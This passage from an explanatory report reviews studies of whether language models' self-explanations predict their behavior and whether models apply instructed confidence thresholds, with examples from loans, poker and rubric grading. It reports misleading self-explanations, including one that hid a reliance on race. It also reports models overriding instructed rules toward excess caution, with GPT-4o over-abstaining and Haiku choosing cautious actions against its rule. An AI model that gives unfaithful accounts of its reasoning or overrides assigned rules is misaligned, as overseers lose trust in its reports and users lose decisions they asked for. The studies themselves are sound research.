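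| Model | Observers right without explanation | Observers right with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations made observers' predictions more accurate for all 18 models, but only by 4 to 11 percentage points. The NSG, the share of the possible improvement achieved, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even with explanations, observers got at least 17% of their predictions wrong for every model. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG, so larger models do not reliably explain themselves better.

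Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. An observer who knew each model's most common answer to every changed case would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%.

All five observers were models, so the figures may differ for human readers. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both people and models, using questions from the StrategyQA dataset. Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

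### Where the improvement comes from

An explanation might help because it describes the model's own decision, or because any sensible discussion of the case would help. To separate these possibilities, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The difference was largest in the GPT-5 family, where NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

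A different model's explanation of its own answer to the same question therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks, though other researchers dispute this.

Much of the improvement came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model had kept its answer, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. For example, an explanation that mentions only age and chest pain usefully suggests that a change in cholesterol won't matter. But the two strongest observers made this mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the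 other three. A knowledgeable reader may therefore gain less than the headline figures suggest.

Some explanations misled observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted staying on course in both cases.

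The last column of the table counts cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this egregious unfaithfulness in a summary of the work. It occurred in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The explanation may not have caused all of these errors, because all five observers might have got some of the cases wrong without it.

These failures did not mainly involve sensitive attributes. In the income task, they were about equally common whether or not the changed case differed in race, sex or age. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, they were 83% more common when the changed case differed in radiation therapy, possibly because some medical factors are hard for the models to explain. Individual explanations could still hide a sensitive factor. For one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status,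 but it changed its answer when those attributes changed.

NSG also differed greatly between tasks, at 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made observers' predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%.

### How both results can be true

An explanation can improve predictions on average and still give the wrong threshold. Suppose the heart disease model's explanation is that its answer would have changed if the patient were under 50, but the answer changes only below 42. Running the case with the age set to 49 would show that the explanation is false.

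Suppose an observer has to predict the model's answers to ten changed versions of the same patient. Six differ only in cholesterol, and the model still predicts heart disease in all of them. The other four change only the patient's age, to 35, 38, 45 and 48, and the model changes its answer only at 35 and 38. Without the explanation, the observer gets six right. With it, the observer expects the answer to change at all four ages but not with cholesterol, and gets eight right. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, higher than any of the 18 models achieved overall, even though the stated age boundary is eight years off.

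The false boundary misleads the observer only about patients between 42 and 50, so it barely lowers the observer's average accuracy when few test cases fall in that range. If every test case fell there, an observer who followed the explanation would get them all wrong. The 2025 experiment was much closer to this second case, because asking for the smallest edit makes the model choose a patient right beside its supposed boundary.

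The 2026 experiment also could not detect small errors in a numerical boundary, because the researchers had grouped numbers into bands. In the heart disease data, the age bands were under 40, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, and over 60. The model therefore received the same age band for patients aged 41 and 49, and no test case could show whether its decision would change at 42 or at 48.

The two experiments had no models in common, so newer models may also have become better at locating their boundaries. The 2026 results can't show whether this happened, because knowing which attributes matter was often enough to help the observers.

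A bank could use the loan model's explanations to choose which attributes to test, and then run altered applications to find where the decision changes. Suppose the model refuses an application at an income of $30,000 but approves it at $62,000. The bank tries the midpoint, $46,000, and then keeps trying the midpoint between the highest income refused and the lowest approved. Five trials locate the change within a $1,000 range, if the model answers consistently and changes its decision only once between the two original incomes.

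## Whether models can apply a threshold they are given

Suppose a bank's loan model stated that it refers applications when its confidence is below 80%, but the bank finds that it refers them only below 60%. The bank could write the 80% rule into the prompt, but this works only if the model can compare its confidence with a number and act on the result. A model that can't do this will also fail to apply a threshold it stated itself, however well it can describe its own rule, unless its usual behavior already matches that threshold.

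Researchers choose a threshold, give it to a model, and test whether the model applies it. None of the models in these experiments stated a rule, so the results show whether a model could follow a threshold it was given, but not whether it follows one it states itself.

### A scoring scheme with a built-in threshold

On an ordinary test, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so guessing never lowers the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and scoring answers according to it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

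If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

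| Chance of being right | Average score for answering at t = 0.5 (a mistake costs 1) | At t = 0.75 (costs 3) | At t = 0.9 (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Another version of the scheme gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. The best policy is still to answer only when the probability of being correct, p, is above t, because answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t.

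A model that scores below zero on the first version would have done better to abstain every time. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* quotes results from a later paper by Kalai and colleagues in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on short factual questions. Their average scores were between −0.05 and −0.31 at a threshold of 0.75, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 0.9, although all four abstained more as the threshold rose. A negative score could mean that a model applied the wrong threshold, or that it applied the right one but overestimated its chance of being correct.

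### Small models that ignore the number

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon designed experiments to separate these explanations. The main experiments cover twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so the twelve provide less evidence than twelve separate models would.

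Each prompt contained a trivia question followed by an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below the threshold. Some runs added a line with an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
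| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A higher threshold should make a model abstain more, or at least no less. Without the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 points (before rounding). The models abstained on only 4% of questions when given no rule, so they did react to having one, but the number in it had little effect.

The extra line had a far larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 points, so the 91% figure alone could mislead an evaluator into concluding that the models were applying a strict threshold. Other wordings of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates from 9% to 35%. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

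A model can follow the rule and still abstain at about the same rate at every threshold. Nine of the twelve checkpoints reported at least 90% confidence in more than four-fifths of their answers, and a model that confident should answer nearly everything at any of these thresholds. A model that put almost every answer below 50% should abstain almost every time, as these models did with the extra line. This explanation is less plausible for four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line and so could have abstained more or less often. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

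Moon found clearer evidence by comparing models' decisions on the same question at five thresholds. If a model's confidence stays fixed and it declines a question at one threshold, it should not answer at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. However, changing the number in the prompt might also have changed the model's confidence, so some of these reversals may not be failures to apply the threshold.

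### Supplying the probability as well

A model could fail these tests because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon removed that difficulty by showing each model a question with the model's own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then repeating the threshold rule and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The supplied probabilities were 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%.

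At 60% to 85%, the correct decision depends on the threshold: the model should answer when it is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 20% and 40% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both. A model that merely became more cautious when given a larger number would abstain more in all seven cases, including those where the rule requires no change.

Moon's measure, a difference in differences, subtracts this general caution. Let G(c, t) be the probability that the model gives its answer when the supplied probability is c and the threshold is t. The measure is

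E = average of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)] over c = 60%, 70%, 80%, 85%
  − average of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)] over c = 20%, 40%, 95%

Suppose raising the threshold makes a model 20 percentage points less likely to answer in the four cases where it should change its decision, and 15 points less likely in the other three. Then E is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, which is small because most of the change was general caution. E is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

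The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. A low score doesn't always mean that a model ignores the threshold, because a model with the correct switching points can score 0.22, or even 0.05, if its decisions change gradually around them. Moon therefore also estimated the switching points. For the final version of OLMo 3, they were 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, so raising the threshold by 40 points raised the switching point by 13. Tulu 3's switching points fell as the threshold rose, and OLMo 2's decisions barely changed with the supplied probability.

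Some models may have failed because they did not fully rely on the probability they were given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave roughly equal weight to the supplied probability and their own estimate of whether the answer was right. A model whose own estimate is 30% has some reason to withhold the answer even if the prompt gives 80%. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its failure is better evidence that it could not apply the threshold.

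### A soft threshold in GPT-4o

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. They mainly tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model from 2024. The experiment had four phases, all using factual questions with four possible answers.

In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers took the probability a model assigned to its chosen option and adjusted it to match how often such answers were correct on other questions. This measured the model's confidence before it had the option to abstain.

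The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining, but gave no numerical threshold for using it. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. It switched from abstaining to answering at a confidence of about 77%. The prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a lower switching point.

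In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity on 25 where the preference was weak, and used the difference as a steering vector. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the vector lowered the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

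Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence and a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into decisions. The first share is partly built into the method, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option. The model picks whichever option has the highest probability, so moving probability away from abstaining reduces abstention almost by definition. The steering vector may also contain a direct preference for answering. This phase of the experiment shows that activity related to confidence can control abstention, but it doesn't cleanly separate a shift in confidence from a change in how the model acts on it.

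The fourth phase supplied thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, then output its answer if the rating was above the threshold and "5" if it was below. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its own confidence affected the decision about as strongly as the threshold did. From the fitted curve, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

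T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction would have T equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Solving the equation for confidence gives its switching point at each instructed threshold.

| Threshold in the prompt | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
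| Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time | 60% | 71% | 82% | 93% | above 100% |

GPT-4o was therefore far too cautious, especially at low thresholds. It should never abstain at a threshold of 10%, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Yet it abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold, according to Moon. At a fixed threshold, its probability of abstaining also changed gradually, falling from 75% to 25% as its confidence rose by about 38 points.

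The size of the error is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers measured confidence. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, and these ratings correlated with the first measure at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure predicted abstention independently of the other. GPT-4o may have been comparing the threshold with a form of confidence that neither measure fully captures. If so, part of its apparent excess caution would be due to measurement error.

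The other models also responded to thresholds, but the multiplier on confidence varied. It was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek's multiplier was closest to the ideal value of 1. DeepSeek was also the only model that the researchers allowed long replies, because it kept writing them despite the instructions. Working through the comparison in words may have helped it, but a result from one model isn't enough to show that.

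Gemma's result depended on finding the right prompt. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% when given the wording used for GPT-4o. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way is a fair test of whether the model can respond to thresholds at all, but someone who writes a single prompt can't expect the same response.

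### Three framings of the same decision

The most favourable results come from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder. They asked nine models to decide whether to screen patients for kidney disease, whether to vote against a player in the deception game Werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment to favour. Each kind of decision had 500 cases.

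The researchers presented each threshold in three ways. For kidney disease, one prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, which didn't mention a threshold, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.

All three imply the same decision. If the probability of disease is p and missing it costs r times as much as an unnecessary screening, failing to screen costs rp on average and screening costs 1 − p. Screening is better when rp > 1 − p, which means

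p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. The bet also breaks even at 20%, where its average gain, 4p, equals its average loss, 1 − p. Smolin and Wilder used values of r from 2 to 19, which gave thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

To find the thresholds the models actually used, the researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from a model's answers to several prompts, using the probability the model reported to set the scale. If a model followed every version of the 20% rule, all three of its switching points would be at 20% on this scale.

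Smolin and Wilder plot these switching points for three models. The switching points of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were often far from the instructed thresholds and differed between the three framings. Those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models, were close to the instructed thresholds in every framing.

In a separate test of all nine models, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices in two framings and used it to predict the model's choices in the third, changing only the instructed threshold. For the most capable models, the predictions almost perfectly separated the cases where the model acted from those where it didn't. They were considerably worse for weaker models. This is better evidence of a trend with capability than a plot of three models.

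These results concern whether a model's decisions match its reported probabilities. A model that reported a 30% risk for every healthy patient and screened them all under a 20% rule would still appear to apply the threshold correctly.

A model's confidence about the same case can change each time it reasons about it, which makes a stated threshold harder to test. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times and were asked for a probability repeatedly after each round. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which round of reasoning came before. If the loan model reports 78% confidence in one conversation and decides in another where its confidence is 83%, it can seem to break an 80% rule that it applied correctly. Collecting the confidence and the decision in the same conversation avoids this, but it also lets the model adjust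 one to fit the other.

### Why the results differ

The three studies used different models and gave them different tasks.

| | Moon | Kumaran and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | GPT-4o and three open models | Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| What the probability concerns | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Whether a patient is ill, a player is a werewolf, or an experiment has a given result |
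| Reasoning before the decision | Not requested | Mostly prevented | Requested |
| Main thresholds | 50% to 90% | 0% to 100% | 5% to 33.3% |
| Response to the threshold | Almost none | In the right direction, but too cautious and gradual | Close to the instruction in the strongest models |

Capability explains part of the difference. In Moon's study, when the prompt supplied the probability, the larger model responded more to the threshold than the smaller one in three model families. The difference-in-differences score rose from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and from 0.15 to 0.46 between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Each larger model's score is based on only 20 questions.

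Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found a similar trend in a game where the threshold is only implied. Models from 2024 and 2025 could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results they could see. The best policy is to pass whenever the teammate is more likely to be right. Nearly all the models passed more questions to a better teammate. After controlling for obvious signs of difficulty, they were also somewhat more likely to keep questions they could answer, but this partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Newer models generally did better. Some models hardly ever passed a question, even when the teammate had been right every time, which lowers their scores however well they could judge their own answers.

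Scores also depend on the task, particularly on whether the model is judging its own answer. Moon repeated the test with supplied probabilities but removed the question and the model's answer, leaving an abstract choice about an unspecified quiz question. The average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182, and the scores of Tulu 3's checkpoints rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. The exact values are uncertain because this version used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold, but the same models clearly did better at the comparison without their own answers in view.

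A model that can apply a threshold to a supplied probability may not apply it to its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with the probability supplied, but when it judged its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results all concern events outside the model, so they don't show that it would apply a 90% threshold as well to its own answers.

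Reasoning could also account for some of the gap. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every decision, which lets a model write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. More reasoning helped models choose well between acting and escalating in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. But it did not fix the problem in a small model. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of Moon's questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 questions. About a fifth of its replies ran out of space before the reasoning ended, and these counted as abstentions.

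A mismatch between a small model's stated threshold and its later decisions is therefore weak evidence about its self-knowledge, because the model might fail to follow any threshold, even one it is given. That explanation is less plausible for a model like GPT-5.6 Terra, at least when it can reason first and the rule concerns something outside itself.

### Training the model or moving the threshold outside it

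Moon also tried to teach the final version of OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and none at 0.9, so it answered fewer as the threshold rose, as it should. But at 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered at least as many as at 0.5. Asking it to keep its reply to a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

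Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, and it almost never answered a question that it had declined at a lower threshold. Asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75. These results come from one training run, which also used more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

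Another option is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions instead of showing it examples. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method meant to let models adjust when they abstain based on a threshold in the prompt. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

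Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each of the twelve original checkpoints answer every question, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was true. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgments into probabilities, and the software released an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold. It released 46% of answers at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method scored better for all twelve checkpoints than the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. The models' judgments therefore contained information about their accuracy that their abstention decisions did not use well.

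The conversion needs to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the software released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. Fitting the conversion also requires enough cases with known outcomes. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, 100 graded questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

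## Where the rule is lost between reasoning and action

When the loan model breaks an 80% rule, it may have misjudged its confidence, drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct figure, or reached the right conclusion and then acted differently. In 2026, a researcher used Texas Hold'em poker to separate these failures. Poker suits this because a simulator can calculate a reference action for every decision.

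Each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). If nobody has bet, the player can check (stay in without betting).

### The pot-odds rule

A player's equity is the chance of winning if the hand is played to the end. The simulator estimates it by dealing the unseen cards at random many times and counting the wins. A player compares this chance with the pot odds, the smallest chance of winning at which a call pays off.

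Suppose the pot already holds 150 chips and calling costs 50. Winning gains 150 chips and losing costs 50, so a call with a chance p of winning gains on average

150p − 50(1 − p) = 200p − 50

This is positive when p is above 25%, which is the call divided by the pot after the call, 50/(150 + 50). A player with a 40% chance of winning gains 30 chips on average by calling, and one with a 20% chance loses 10. The calculation leaves out ties and any later betting.

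In the prompt for the main diagnosis, the researcher instructed the agent to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if its equity was more than five percentage points above them, and call otherwise. In the example, it should fold below 25%, call from 25% to 30% and raise above 30%. The agent had to write its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines, followed by an action for the simulator to carry out. It was therefore restating an assigned rule, as in the tests of instructed confidence thresholds, rather than describing its own practice.

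This layout lets readers check separately whether the stated decision follows from the agent's own figures and rule, and whether the action matches that decision. These invented results for the same hand show what each kind of error would look like.

| Simulated chance of winning | Agent's estimate | What the rule requires for that estimate | Stated decision | Action | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
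| 40% | 42% | Raise | Raise | Raise | No error |
| 15% | 42% | Raise | Raise | Raise | Bad input |
| 24% | 27% | Call | Call | Call | Borderline case |
| 40% | 42% | Raise | Call | Call | Misapplied rule |
| 40% | 42% | Raise | Raise | Call | Decision not carried out |

### Agents usually carry out the decision they state

Claude Haiku 4.5 took a different action from the one it had stated in 0.7% of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. When the researcher instead inferred the decision from phrases in the agents' free-text reasoning, the mismatch appeared to be 22% to 26%. Most of this apparent gap came from the scoring method, which can fail when, for example, an agent considers folding, rejects the idea and calls.

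The low rates are also easy to achieve, because the agent writes its decision and then repeats it almost immediately in the same reply. They are weak evidence about agents that act through tools over many steps, where a model can refuse a request in words and still make the tool call.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a larger problem, a "knowing–doing gap" in which models' actions depart from their reasoning. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a 3 and a 10 were a weak hand and that folding was best, but then raised. GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models, including itself, for consistency with the action, and average scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2. These scores depend on a model's reading of free text, and they don't show whether the decision contradicted the reasoning or the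 action contradicted the decision.

### Errors in reaching the decision

The models' decisions differed from the reference action far more often than their actions differed from their stated decisions. The published shares imply that Haiku made a classifiable error in about 34% of its decisions and DeepSeek in about 37%, though for different reasons.

Misapplied rules accounted for 33.4% of Haiku's errors, with the rest split roughly evenly between bad inputs and borderline cases. Of DeepSeek's 466 errors, only 8.4% were misapplied rules, while 51.5% came from bad inputs and 40.1% were borderline. Of all the decisions the researcher could fully read, Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% and DeepSeek in 3.1%. These rates may be slightly low, because a misapplied rule counts only if the agent's inputs were correct. An agent that misjudged its equity and also contradicted its rule would presumably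 count as having a bad input.

DeepSeek's reply was fully readable in only 62% of cases, against 95% for Haiku, because DeepSeek sometimes stopped before giving the labelled answer. But the unreadable replies are unlikely to explain the difference in how often the two models misapplied the rule. To match Haiku's 11.3%, DeepSeek would have had to misapply it in about 25% of the unreadable cases, eight times its rate in the readable ones.

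When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time. The researcher then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of its hand or its position at the table. This instruction cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% and raised agreement with the reference action by eight points. (The starting rate differs from 11.3%, so the two comparisons evidently counted different sets of decisions.) In at least half of the failures, therefore, Haiku could compare the two numbers but let other considerations override the rule.

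Some of those considerations may have been good. The prompt's formula gives pot odds of zero when nobody has bet, so the rule, taken literally, requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Most players would check a weak hand in that position, but an agent that did so would break the rule. The near-uniform caution also depends on how often the rule required a raise. When it did, an agent could only err toward caution, because no action is bolder than a raise.

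Adding the rule to the prompt did not reliably improve play either. A separate comparison used four agents: one given no strategy, one told to reason step by step, one told to play a "tight-aggressive" character, and one given the pot-odds rule. The researcher ran 200 hands with each of three models.

| Agreement with the reference action | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
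|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Tight-aggressive character | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Pot-odds rule | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

The researcher reports a borderline difference between strategies for Haiku (p = 0.04), but recalculating from the percentages and decision counts gives about 0.14. Only Flash-Lite's results differ between strategies by clearly more than chance, and it scored lowest with the rule. The prompt containing the rule told the agent to make the comparison "mentally" and reply with the action alone. Haiku and Flash-Lite therefore could not work through the rule in writing, whereas DeepSeek-Reasoner reasons before it replies by default. This may be why only DeepSeek scored highest with the rule, although its lead could be due to chance.

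This evidence all comes from one game, in which the agents did not choose their strategies. It can show that a model sometimes restates a rule and then contradicts it a line later, but not how often a model would do so with a rule it had stated for itself.

### Editing the reasoning to see whether the decision follows

Somov and colleagues edited the rubrics, checklists and queries that models had written before deciding. They used tasks in which the written structure fully determines the answer, so each edit should lead to one particular answer.

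In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking up to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade should equal the number marked true. Qwen3 8B marked seven items true for one answer and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false and presented the edited rubric as the start of the model's own reply, leaving only the grade for it to fill in. The model then gave the correct grade, 6. For another student, the model marked only four items true but gave a grade of 6, and the paper mistakenly describes that rubric as supporting the 6.

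The other tasks were checking a claim with a list of yes-or-no questions and checking a statement by writing a query to run on a table. The main results are averages over eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Decision matches the model's own structure | Also matches after the edit | Also matches after the edit, with the strongest instruction to trust the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
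| Chemistry grading | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| Checking claims | 74% | 27% | 32% |
| Checking statements against tables | 24% | 14% | 13% |

The models appeared consistent mainly when checking claims. With tables, their answers usually contradicted their own queries before anyone had edited them.

The paper's headline figure is that models failed to update their decisions in up to 60% of cases. This comes from the claims task, where Qwen3 8B fell furthest, from 93% to 29%. A fuller set of results in the same paper shows it falling from 72% to 31% on that task, and no model falling by more than 41 points. The size of the effect on claims is therefore uncertain, although both sets show a drop for every model.

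A model might reasonably reject an edited checklist that contradicts the evidence. To test this explanation, Somov and colleagues warned the models that someone might have altered the structure and told them to treat it as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. This barely helped, as the last column of the table shows. But in the claims task, some models may not have known exactly which rule to follow. The written instructions were only to base the verdict on the checklist and didn't explain how to combine the answers, although the worked examples in the prompt may have conveyed the method.

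Models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. The two kinds of edit were tested on different cases, because the researchers could correct only structures that the model had got wrong. Those cases may have been harder to begin with, so the difference may not mean that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

Larger models did better at grading. In the fuller results, four models with 14 to 235 billion parameters matched their rubrics both before and after the edit in 64% to 75% of cases. Fine-tuning that rewarded preferred answers raised Qwen3 8B's rate from 52% to 73% on grading but left it at 29% on claims.

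### Moving the rule into code

Somov and colleagues also tested having software tools do the final step instead of the model. In the grading task, the model still filled in the rubric, but a tool calculated the grade from its true and false marks. In the claims and table tasks, tools worked out the verdict or ran the query. The drop after editing fell below three points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were small models that had trouble passing a rubric to the tool, such as Gemma 2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on grading.

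The paper concludes that models mostly struggled to calculate the decision rather than ignored the structure. The tool experiment can't establish this, because the model only has to copy its checklist into the tool. A model that would have ignored the checklist no longer gets to choose the verdict. In the main results, Qwen3 8B's verdicts matched its unedited checklists 93% of the time, so it probably didn't fail after the edit because it had difficulty combining a few yes-or-no answers.

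Making decisions follow the structure also did not make them more accurate. Across up to twelve models, the tool barely changed average accuracy on grading (28% to 29%) and lowered it on claims (59% to 50%) and tables (49% to 28%). A tool runs a badly written query exactly as written, but a model that ignores its own query can still guess the right answer.

The pot-odds rule in the poker study is sound, so code that applied it to the agents' own estimates would eliminate the errors that came from misapplying it. On the published figures, that would reduce Haiku's errors from about 34% of decisions to 23%, but DeepSeek's only from 37% to 34%, because most of DeepSeek's errors came from bad estimates or borderline cases. DeepSeek's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the simulated chance in 64.2% of decisions, and four-fifths of its larger misses were too low. If those low estimates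 reflect the same caution that led Haiku to override the rule, the code's decisions would reflect it too.

Dai and colleagues first trained a model on expert play and rewarded it for better moves, but its reasoning improved more in style than in accuracy. Their final system instead calls a poker solver, a program that calculates strong strategies, for both the action and the supporting figures. The model then explains the choice. This system can play well and give accurate explanations, but the explanations describe the solver's strategy, so their accuracy is not evidence of how the model would decide alone.

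Software that applies the 80% rule corrects the bank's loan model only if the model was using that rule but applying it badly. If the model stated the rule but in practice referred all large loans to an officer, whatever its confidence, the software would replace the model's actual policy with the stated one. Large loans that used to reach an officer would then be approved whenever the model reported at least 80% confidence. The bank might prefer that policy, but it should compare losses under both before switching, since the old referrals may have caught bad loans.

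## Stated values and later choices

Software can apply an 80% rule for the bank's loan model because the rule sets the exact point where the outcome changes. It can't apply a ranking of values in the same way. Suppose the model's stated ranking puts honesty towards applicants above loyalty to the bank. An applicant then asks whether another lender would offer a better rate, and the model has information that one would. Under its ranking, the model should tell the applicant, even though keeping quiet would be more loyal to the bank.

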